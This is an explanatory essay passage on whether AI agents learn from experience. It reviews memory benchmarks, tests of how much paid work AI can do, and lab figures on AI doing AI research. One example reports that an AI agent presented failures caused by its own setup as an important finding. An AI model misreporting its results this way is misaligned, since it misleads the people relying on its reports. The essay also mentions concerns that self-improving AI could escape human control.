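If the matrix *W* is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers. An add-on made of two smaller matrices, *B* (4,000 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,000), holds only 128,000. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. According to Transformer, such add-ons work for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

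Besides preventing forgetting, freezing a released model keeps users from retraining it. If every conversation changed its weights, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could gradually wear away its original training.

### Keeping experience outside the weights

Suppose an AI agent files insurance claims for a veterinary practice, and an insurer rejects one because the invoice combines the drugs and the consultation in a single charge. The agent can keep this lesson in several ways without any change to its weights.

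If the agent's context window is long enough, it can keep the whole record, including the rejected claim and the corrected one. Transformer reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. But as the record grows, the model has to process more text for each new claim, and a busy practice will eventually fill any window.

The agent could instead write itself a note to list drugs separately for this insurer. Reading the note takes almost no compute, but its usefulness depends on the agent's judgement when writing it. If the real problem was a missing signature, the agent will follow a useless rule for months.

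The system could also store thousands of past claims and retrieve the few that most resemble the current one. It then doesn't have to decide in advance which details matter, but its search has to find the right claim. Or it could write a program that splits the invoice into separate lines. It can test the program on old claims before relying on it, and the program will do the same thing every time, so it won't adapt if the insurer changes its form.

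### Six jobs with hidden regularities

To test whether agents benefit from such methods, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, designed six jobs with regularities that a model can discover only by doing the work. An AI system has to:

- answer 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names
- fix 19 bugs in two software projects
- work out which radio channels are in use from 90 scans
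- estimate survival rates for a fictional disease from five biased studies
- forecast a furniture retailer's sales over 12 rounds
- play 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits.

The database, for instance, lists electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and each one lowers its reward. After 20 questions the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

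A strong model could score well on these jobs without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore test each system with its accumulated experience and again with its memory wiped before every question. The difference is the gain. They then divide it by the most the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without),

where *r* is the average reward and *r_max* is the highest reward possible. In an invented example with a maximum of 1, one system scores 0.20 without experience and 0.40 with it. Its normalized gain is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25 per cent. Another goes from 0.70 to 0.80, which is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33 per cent. It gained half as many points but covered more of the distance it had left. A system that fell from 0.50 to 0.45 would score −10 per cent, because its experience made it worse.

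The table shows the average normalized gain for three models and three kinds of memory. The best result was 25.4 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work in context.

| Model | Full record in context | Its own notes | Retrieved memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | Not tested |

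Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than dedicated memory systems. The full record did produce the best result, but a retrieval system called Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and the notes did slightly better with Gemini, though by less than the margin of error. The clearest failure was ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook. With GPT-5.4, it gained 8.6 per cent and cost more than three times as much to run as the full record.

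Memory sometimes made performance worse. In the poker job, Sonnet won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it used its own notes, compared with 317 when it had no memory of earlier hands. In the sales job, one agent concluded from its latest feedback that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed, and forecast flat sales for five years. After the next round of feedback, it forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year for the same bed. It reacted to the latest result and ignored its longer experience of the market.

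No learner could reach a normalized gain of 100 per cent, because the maximum reward assumes knowledge that a learner can only get along the way. To earn it on the database questions, a system would have to answer the first one without looking at the database. On the radio scans, it would have to list all 13 channels from the start, although some don't transmit until scan 31 or later. It isn't clear how close a very good learner could get, so Sonnet's gain of 25.4 per cent doesn't mean that it learned a quarter of what it could have.

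Two or three experts in each field checked that the jobs were realistic and learnable, but Asawa and colleagues report no human scores on them. They tested only models from before the summer of 2026 and did not test any system that updates its weights.

### Remembering a task and getting better at new ones

If an AI system solves familiar tasks more efficiently, that shows it remembered something, but only improvement on new tasks shows that its experience made it more capable in general. Similarly, a pianist who practises 25 pieces should get better at playing them, but she may also get better at sight-reading, which would help her with pieces she has never seen.

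*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures whether a system keeps and reuses what it learns. It uses the coloured-grid puzzles from the first edition of ARC-AGI, in which a solver has to infer a hidden rule from examples. The system works through 200 puzzles in sequence, eight for each of 25 rules. Each rule returns with a new grid every time, often after a long gap, so remembering an old answer doesn't help.

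For each puzzle, the system has a budget of 16 points and can submit an answer or ask for a worked example. Each wrong answer or example uses one point, up to eight of each, and failing to solve the puzzle counts as using the full budget. A system that asks for three examples and makes one mistake before solving the puzzle has used 4 of its 16 points, or 25 per cent.

After the stream, the researchers freeze the system and give it two tests of 100 puzzles. One uses new grids for the 25 familiar rules, and the other uses rules that never appeared in the stream. They compare the system with a copy whose memory they wiped:

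share saved = (U_wiped − U) / U_wiped,

where *U* is the average share of the budget used. If the wiped copy uses 80 per cent and the experienced one uses 60, experience has saved 25 per cent.

The main comparison used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with about nine billion weights.

| What Qwen kept from the stream | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, with the harness as supplied | −1% | −1% |
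| The worked examples it had asked for | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Updated weights | 57% | 29% |

For the stored programs, a procedure prompted the model to write Python code for each rule, stored the code if it reproduced the worked examples, and ran it when the rule came up again. This saved even more with a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash: 81 per cent on familiar rules. On unseen rules it saved 5 per cent, which was within the margin of error, and the other model showed no measurable benefit on unseen rules either.

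Notes did poorly in GLM's case because its harness often didn't show it the right one. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but the harness showed it only six notes at a time, chosen before the next puzzle was known. These included the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns. GLM still saved 25 per cent on familiar rules and about 8 per cent on unseen ones over repeated runs. The 8 per cent saving was the only measurable improvement on unseen rules from notes.

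When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write, check and reuse a program for each rule, the same harness saved 74 per cent on familiar rules. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, made no measurable saving in any of three harnesses as supplied, but saved 62 to 72 per cent with similar instructions. These models can therefore keep a useful lesson, but a person had to tell them what kind to keep. A new clerk might also need that advice at first, but probably not after seeing the same form five times.

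### What the weight-trained model learned from its teacher

Only updating Qwen's weights helped it much with unseen rules. It solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles after training, compared with 13 to 26 before. This is the best evidence in the five studies that experience can make a model better at new tasks, but Qwen had a lot of help.

Qwen learned by imitating GLM. Whenever Qwen reached a new situation in a puzzle, GLM supplied its own reply, and training adjusted Qwen's weights towards that reply. GLM could already solve more than 90 of the 100 unseen puzzles, so Qwen was learning a skill that its teacher already had, much as an apprentice does, but with guidance on every move. GLM supplied about 21,000 replies over 200 puzzles, roughly a hundred per puzzle. The training took 263 hours of processor time and, with GLM's replies, cost about $1,250.

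Some of the improvement also came from Qwen learning to use its tools, since before training it did worse with the harness than without it. When the researchers gave untrained Qwen the written playing rules that GLM had read, it solved 22 to 33 of the unseen puzzles. After training it solved many more, so it evidently learned something about the puzzles too.

Having a good teacher doesn't fully explain the weight-training result. In another run, GLM wrote programs and notes for Qwen, and both had the expert instructions. Qwen saved 34 per cent on familiar rules but nothing measurable on unseen ones. However, Qwen had far less of GLM's guidance in this run than in the weight training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing weights. Two attempts to train Qwen with less reliance on imitation, including one that rewarded it only for solving puzzles, didn't work reliably.

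Lenton and colleagues found no measurable forgetting of the 25 rules, as replay should ensure, since each round of training drew on all the earlier puzzles. They did not give the test to people or check whether the training had damaged unrelated abilities, such as translation. They ran most of their experiments on relatively small models and the easiest of the three ARC editions, so their results may not hold for the best current models.

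An AI assistant in use usually has no stronger model to comment on each step. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that learns from its own work instead. When it fails at a task, another model analyses what went wrong and writes an instruction for next time, such as to check that a file exists before reading it. The system also trains the model's weights on later attempts, but only while the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard. It discards attempts from before the latest instruction, so that training doesn't penalise the model for a mistake the instruction has already corrected.

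In a test of simulated workdays, the system raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, from 21.4 to 40.6 per cent, almost level with GPT-5.2's 41.1 per cent without the system. The written instructions alone improved a model's accuracy by at most about a third, so the weight updates seem to have contributed a good deal. But the simulated office keeps the same rules from day to day and provides feedback on every task, which is more feedback than real offices usually give. A separate model also scores the attempts used in training.

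### Learning a method from an example

In *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents learn from solved examples before facing a related problem. In one part of the benchmark, the agent reads an incomplete mystery story, such as an account of a failed rescue, and asks up to 20 questions to find out what happened. Before the final mystery, it works through six others with progressively shorter hints, and it can see all six solutions. The researchers compare its scores on the final mystery with and without that experience.

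Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. The other four models' scores changed by −3.8 to +5.9 points, which could have been chance. All five did much better while they still had hints. The models often settled on one plausible twist without checking the rest of the story, although the earlier solutions showed how much a full explanation had to cover.

Another part shows the agent one example of a computation and then asks for the result with different inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94 per cent of the new problems when it received the example's answer with an explanation and working code, but only 6 per cent when it received the answer alone. All seven models tested showed a gap of at least 32 percentage points. They were much better at applying a method they had been given than at working it out from an answer.

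The answer alone still helped the stronger models somewhat. Among the problems that GPT-5.4 answered under every condition, it got 56.5 per cent right with no example, 73.9 per cent with the example's answer and 95.7 per cent with the explanation and code as well. The answer presumably helped because the model could check its own program against it.

The last part puts the agent in charge of a simulated vending business for a year. It has no comparison run without experience, so it measures how well an agent keeps a business going but not how much of that comes from learning. In a year without incidents, the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished with a profit of $495, but its balance was negative for so long that it averaged −$10.

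People checked the mystery solutions and regraded a sample of the agents' attempts. Their grades agreed closely with the automatic ones. The main results include scores only for AI models.

### Five assignments in a row

The *Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on work closer to ordinary employment. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, covering 89 occupations from finance to healthcare. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and the later ones depend on things it could have learned earlier, such as a client's preferences or how to use a particular tool. The models' weights stay fixed, but the software that runs them can keep notes and files.

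The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 5 model, passed 47.67 per cent of the 600 assignments and completed all five assignments in 23.3 per cent of the sequences. Letting systems revise a failed submission after feedback raised the typical result by 5.3 percentage points. This gain isn't evidence of long-term memory, because a second attempt with feedback would help even a system that forgot everything afterwards.

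The main scores are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a system learns nothing and has the same chance *p* of passing any assignment it reaches. Since one failure ends the sequence, the average share of assignments it passes is

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5.

If *p* is 0.76, this comes to about 47 per cent, and the system finishes *p*⁵, or about 25 per cent, of the sequences. The best real system's results are almost the same as this non-learner's. The real system may still have learned something, because a constant pass rate would be a sign of improvement if the later assignments are harder. To find out, the researchers would need to run the same system with its memory wiped between assignments.

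Professionals wrote the assignments and the marking criteria, but the published completion rates cover only AI systems. A human pass rate would be useful because many professionals might also fail an assignment with dozens of strict criteria.

### Faster starts and similar finishes

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on a series of related data problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind a set of measurements, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its whole session and all its files from problem to problem, while another started each problem with its memory wiped.

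Their main measure is the average quality, over the whole time limit, of the best solution an agent has submitted so far, counting zero until it submits one. With a 30-minute limit, a fresh agent that submits a solution worth 80 points after 10 minutes and never improves on it scores 80 × 20 / 30, or 53. An experienced agent that submits an equally good solution after one minute scores 80 × 29 / 30, or 77, gaining 24 points solely by submitting sooner.

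All five agents gained on this measure, from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. But the experienced copies' average lead shrank from 24.0 points a quarter of the way through to 1.2 points by the deadline. At that point, only two of the five agents still did better with experience, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse.

Experience therefore saved these agents time without making them noticeably better at the problems. That can still be valuable in paid work, where an employer may prefer a decent forecast by ten o'clock to a slightly better one by noon. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, so differences between particular agents may not be reliable. They compared the agents with copies whose memory had been wiped and included no human scores.

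### Why the results differ

The studies' results seem to conflict on whether agents benefit from their own experience. All five of Qin and colleagues' agents started faster with it, while most of the harnesses in *Continual-ARC* saved nothing unless they had special instructions. The results probably differ because Qin and colleagues' agents kept their full sessions and working files, while in *Continual-ARC* every puzzle began a new conversation and the agent had only what it had written down and what its harness showed it.

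This fits Asawa and colleagues' finding that the full record usually worked better than an agent's own notes. It also explains why stored programs did so well on familiar puzzles while written playbooks did badly in the six jobs. A puzzle's rule doesn't change, and the system can check its program against examples before saving it. A note about a poker opponent or next year's furniture sales is harder to check, and the facts behind it may change.

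The results give some support to the view that learning within a long context may be enough, at least for short periods of work. But the longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* is 120 poker hands. An agent that keeps everything from six months in a busy office would have far more to search through, and much more of it would be out of date.

Most of the evidence suggests that systems with fixed weights don't reuse what they have learned to do better on new kinds of problem. Their programs and notes saved little or nothing on unseen puzzles, and only one of five models clearly improved at new mysteries. The Qwen model whose weights were trained did improve, but it had a much stronger teacher.

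### Measuring human learning on the same tests

Without human scores, these studies can show that a system improved but not that it learns as well as people do. Improvement is also harder to measure in people than in machines, because researchers can't erase a person's memory. For the database questions, they would need some people to answer all 40 in order and others to answer just one without seeing the rest. With ten people for each question, the second group alone would require 400 people.

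It is hard to guess how people would compare with Sonnet on the six jobs. Someone who has answered 20 questions would probably remember that electronics prices are in cents, and a decent poker player would soon notice an opponent who never folds. But few people could recall the exact frequencies of all 13 radio channels after 90 scans without notes, whereas a model with the full record in its context can look them up. Sonnet's 25.4 per cent could be well below the human figure on some jobs and above it on others.

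## How much paid work AI systems can do, and what that shows about learning

In tests based on paid work, a professional has already done each task, so the AI system's work can be compared with a person's. Most of the memory studies lack such a comparison. These tests are the closest anyone has come to running Nilsson's employment test, although they sample tasks rather than whole jobs.

### Freelance projects

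*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI systems on 240 projects, most of which came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects span 23 kinds of work, from architecture to audio production. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

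The AI system receives the client's brief and files and must produce finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time. The professional's version sets the standard, so it passes by definition. Mazeika and colleagues report no results for a second group of freelancers given the same briefs, some of whom would probably have failed too.

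The best system, an agent called Manus, automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Across the systems, 17.6 per cent of submissions had corrupted files and 35.7 per cent were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes. The most common problem was poor quality, which affected 45.6 per cent of submissions.

Within eight months the best result had risen to 15.8 per cent, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent, which is slightly too high. Fable 5 also leads the table in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but the table includes no GPT-6 models, so the best current systems may do better.

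The models were also given more time and better tools over the same period. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the first systems had one hour per project and few of the relevant programs installed. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. Nobody has rerun the 2025 models under these conditions, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from better models. The fairest comparison is with Claude Opus 4.8, which used the same software as Fable 5 and automated 8.3 per cent, but Fable 5 had three times the budget because its tokens cost more.

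The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge's overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' for older models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for people. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how a judge could go wrong. The client had ordered a floor plan, furniture options and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model that didn't match it. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but current AI judges often can't operate the software well enough to check. This limitation also makes it harder to train AI systems to do such work, because large-scale reinforcement learning needs a reliable automatic score.

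The index leaves out work that involves talking to a client, working in a team or waiting months for a result. A system could therefore automate every project in it and still be unable to run a small design studio.

### Office tasks with everything supplied

AI systems do much better when the work consists of documents and the instructions include all the information needed. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of such work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks cover most of the work activities that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation. For instance, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment, and a supervisor at a detective agency has to turn two investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

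Experts in the occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 per cent of these comparisons and tied 14 per cent, so the experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. In the same month, the best system still scored 4 per cent on the freelance projects.

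OpenAI has since built a harder internal version with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That difference doesn't show how either model compares with a professional, so the February result is still more useful here, even though newer models have overtaken GPT-5.2.

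The results of the two tests differ partly because models are better at producing reports than animation. But preparing a quote is also easier when someone has already found the right price list. In most offices, an employee has to know things like which price list is current and which customer gets an unwritten discount. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models did less well in occupations that depend on building connections over time and working out what a client really wants.

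Brand and Burnham also found that some of the tasks have become easier, because about 5 per cent assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### Partial credit and finished work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on work from its own office, where they had to find some of the context themselves. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Yet a manager would have rejected every submission or sent it back for changes.

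In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. That conclusion was wrong, though a reader might still give the experiment credit for its code and clear write-up.

The models finished none of the tasks, partly because of how Epoch chose them. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the score will stay low however much work the models take over. In a later round, none of six models met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

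The same problem of interpretation affects OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer much as a person would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that these figures come from the part of the test that needs no internet connection. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 72.9 per cent, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

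Long computer tasks have many parts, so a model's score can depend heavily on whether it gets credit for each part or only for finishing the whole task. Suppose a test has ten expense claims, each with ten details to get right. One model gets nine details right in every claim, so it scores 90 per cent with partial credit but zero if only fully correct claims count. Another completes seven claims perfectly and doesn't start the other three, so it scores 70 per cent under either rule. An employer who wanted to stop checking the claims would find the second model more useful, provided it listed the ones it had skipped.

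A partial-credit score sets only an upper limit on the share of tasks completed. A model with 72.6 per cent partial credit might have finished anywhere from none of the tasks to 72.6 per cent of them. The gap between partial credit and completion usually widens as tasks get longer. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each part right will earn 97 per cent partial credit on tasks of any length, but it will finish about 74 per cent of ten-part tasks and only 22 per cent of fifty-part ones.

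### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified notation, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

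where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose *h* is four hours and *k* is 1. The model then has a 50 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task, an 80 per cent chance with a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance with a sixteen-hour task, so its 80 per cent time horizon is one hour. These hours are the time a person would take, and the model may finish in minutes. A model with a four-hour horizon cannot necessarily work through a morning without supervision, because it would fail half of the four-hour tasks.

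GPT-4, from 2023, had a 50 per cent horizon of three and a half minutes, and GPT-5's was 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short and too easy to measure the best models.

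Under the formula, with *k* still at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon should complete 89 per cent. On twenty such tasks, the difference is about two successes, so two lucky attempts, or two tasks that happen to suit the model, could double its estimated horizon. For a more reliable estimate, METR would need many more tasks that take people several days, and paying skilled people to complete them is expensive.

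METR's tasks also leave out most of what an employee knows about her workplace. They come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, and the people METR times have usually never seen the code. In a small check on its own software, METR found that the people who maintained the code could fix problems 5 to 18 times faster than outside programmers. A task that METR counts as 12 hours might therefore take someone who knows the code between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

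That difference is a rough measure of how much people learn on the job. Both the maintainers and the outsiders were skilled programmers, but the maintainers had spent months with this software. A time horizon compares the model only with the outsiders, so even growth from minutes to days doesn't show whether a model would speed up in the same way after a few months with the software.

The method also works poorly outside software. The Center for AI Safety tried to fit time horizons to the freelance projects and found that the models' success rate did not fall on projects that take people longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. We therefore can't use a model's time horizon in software to predict which jobs it could do.

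### Coding activity and finished software

Field studies record what happens when people use AI in their jobs, with the context that tests leave out. In 2024, Cui, Demirer and colleagues reported experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Those with access to GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, completed about 26 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). That version of Copilot was far weaker than today's agents, so the size of the effect is out of date.

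Pull requests are a convenient measure because companies record them automatically. But a developer may split her work into smaller changes, and a change can create more work for the colleague who reviews it. The developers also decided what to build and whether to accept each suggestion, so the experiments show that AI sped up people's work but not whether it could have done the work without them.

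MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads hadn't increased correspondingly.

AI may have sped up only part of the job, which would explain some of this gap. Suppose coding takes 36 of the 100 hours that go into a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The coding now takes about 13 hours, but planning, testing and discussion still take the other 64. A release takes 77 hours instead of 100, so the team can produce 30 per cent more of them. The 36 hours are invented to fit the result. The gap could also have arisen because people wrote more code for each release or started more projects that they never finished.

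If the first explanation is right, the remaining 64 hours are now the important part to automate. Even if AI could code instantly, the same team would still need 64 hours per release and could produce only 56 per cent more releases. The downloads are another reason not to rely on counting output, since a program that nobody wants still counts as a release. But neither study tested an AI system that did the whole job alone, and a company that reorganised its work around AI might get much more out of it than these developers did.

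### From doing the work to learning it

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all of today's remote work "without overfitting" would probably share many of people's general cognitive skills, and could therefore take over new jobs as they appeared. By contrast, when electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could retrain for work that the calculators couldn't do.

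Mazeika and colleagues rule out overfitting, which means doing well on familiar examples without being able to handle new ones. In doing so, they assume much of what someone who doubts the learning claim would want them to show. As with the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, keeping 230 of the 240 projects private doesn't stop a laboratory from training on thousands of similar logos, floor plans and advertisements. A model that had practised on enough of them could pass the hidden projects and still need just as much practice for the next kind of work.

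Laboratories train models for paid work. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. This is a sensible way to make a useful product, but when such a model gets better at office assignments, the improvement may come from practice during training rather than a better ability to learn an employer's way of working.

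In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. Abrupt jumps would be more likely if developers were teaching models one occupation at a time, so this counts somewhat in favour of general ability. However, it is weak evidence for fast learning, because training on many occupations at once would also produce broad gains.

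Low scores are also hard to interpret, because they can depend on the tools a model is given. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-5 automated 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects when it worked through a text command line, but only 0.8 per cent when it used software for operating a graphical desktop, although its ability to learn was the same. Similarly, a person with good ideas for a kitchen might fail if she had to draw it in an unfamiliar program within an hour.

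A model may know how to do a task and still do it unreliably. On a test of financial and business analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5 per cent of the questions right on all five attempts, according to OpenAI. Some questions are harder than others, but if the model had the same chance of success on every question and attempt, that chance would be about 91 per cent. A model can therefore be right most of the time and still be too unreliable for someone to stop checking its work. More practice or a program that checks its answers might fix this.

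### Six weeks in an unfamiliar office

A better test would follow the same people and models through one unfamiliar workplace. Suppose a seed merchant opens its office to researchers for six weeks. Its staff handle quotes, orders and complaints, but the firm has its own stock codes and some unwritten rules, such as never replacing one variety of bean with another without phoning the customer. Experienced clerks from elsewhere and several AI models do the same tasks with the same software. They can ask the staff questions and keep notes, but the models' developers can't retrain them during the test.

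The researchers would also give some of the clerks and some copies of the models a handbook with everything the staff know. Each figure in the invented results below is the share of tasks the firm would accept without changes.

| | Week 1 | Week 1 with handbook | Week 6 without handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 45% | 90% | 85% |
| Model A | 60% | 90% | 62% |
| Model B | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Model C | 40% | 43% | 42% |

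An ordinary benchmark would end in week 1 and put Model A first, perhaps because its developers had trained it on a lot of office work. Learning what the handbook contains could have raised Model A's score by 30 percentage points, but after six weeks it had gained only 2. Model B started below the clerks and gained 40 of a possible 50 points. The clerks gained 40 of a possible 45, so they learned a slightly larger share of the handbook.

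Model C's flat scores are little evidence of how well it learns, because it couldn't do the work even when it had all the information. The researchers would have to give it better tools, or check whether it lacked some basic skill, before testing it again. They could also run each task several times. If Model C succeeded on some attempts at almost every task, its main problem would be reliability, but repeated failure on the same tasks would more likely mean that it lacked a tool or a skill.

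The tasks in week 6 might be easier than those in week 1. To check, the researchers could bring in new clerks and copies of the models with empty memories in the last week. New clerks are needed because nobody can erase a person's memory. The researchers could also save one unfamiliar kind of task, such as arranging an export certificate, for the final days. If the experienced models did better at it than the fresh copies, they would have learned something more general than the firm's stock codes.

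Such a test would be slow but not especially expensive. Paying twenty clerks $30 an hour to work 40 hours a week for six weeks would cost $144,000, about the value of the freelancers' work in the Remote Labor Index.

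## Whether automated AI research could produce a better learner

On the third route from automation to AGI, AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, which speeds up the research and eventually leads to a method that lets machines learn new skills as well as people do. Drexler expected his development services to improve one another in a similar way. A model that learned almost nothing in six weeks at the seed merchant's office could still help create one that learned quickly, if it were good enough at AI research. Machines would have to automate only that occupation, and the better learner could then take on the others.

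Each step depends on an assumption. AI systems can take over the research only if it consists mostly of tasks they can do now or will soon be able to do. The research speeds up only if the time they save isn't lost waiting for computing power or for someone's decision. Faster research produces a better learner only if more experiments would turn up the missing method with the computing power laboratories have. The human brain shows that learning this efficiently is possible, but not whether researchers can achieve it by modifying today's neural networks or how many experiments they would need.

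Laboratories publish figures on the share of their research that AI does, but not on how close they are to a better learning method for AI. Research could become ten times as fast and still produce only models that know more and cost less, but need as much practice as before to learn a new skill.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, or how long people spent checking it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude produces so much code. Gary Marcus called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch" because it showed people directing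 faster coding and not a system improving itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, covers more than code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads," meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

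IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic used its own model to produce these figures from records of its own staff's work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels of AI involvement.

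Claude may also have improved less suddenly than the jump from under 1 to 26 per cent suggests. If Claude fell just short of doing "most" of the work in many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved all of them from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time.

OpenAI also announced that month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern." It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

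Agent time measures how long the agents ran, not how much they accomplished. A day spent on an approach that a person would have dismissed in ten minutes counts as much as a day spent finding a serious bug. OpenAI's figures on success are more informative, though it used an AI classifier to produce them and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, so someone had to monitor the agents. This is consistent with the announcement, since OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction.

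OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The agents did more of every type of work in August than in January, especially writing code, giving technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

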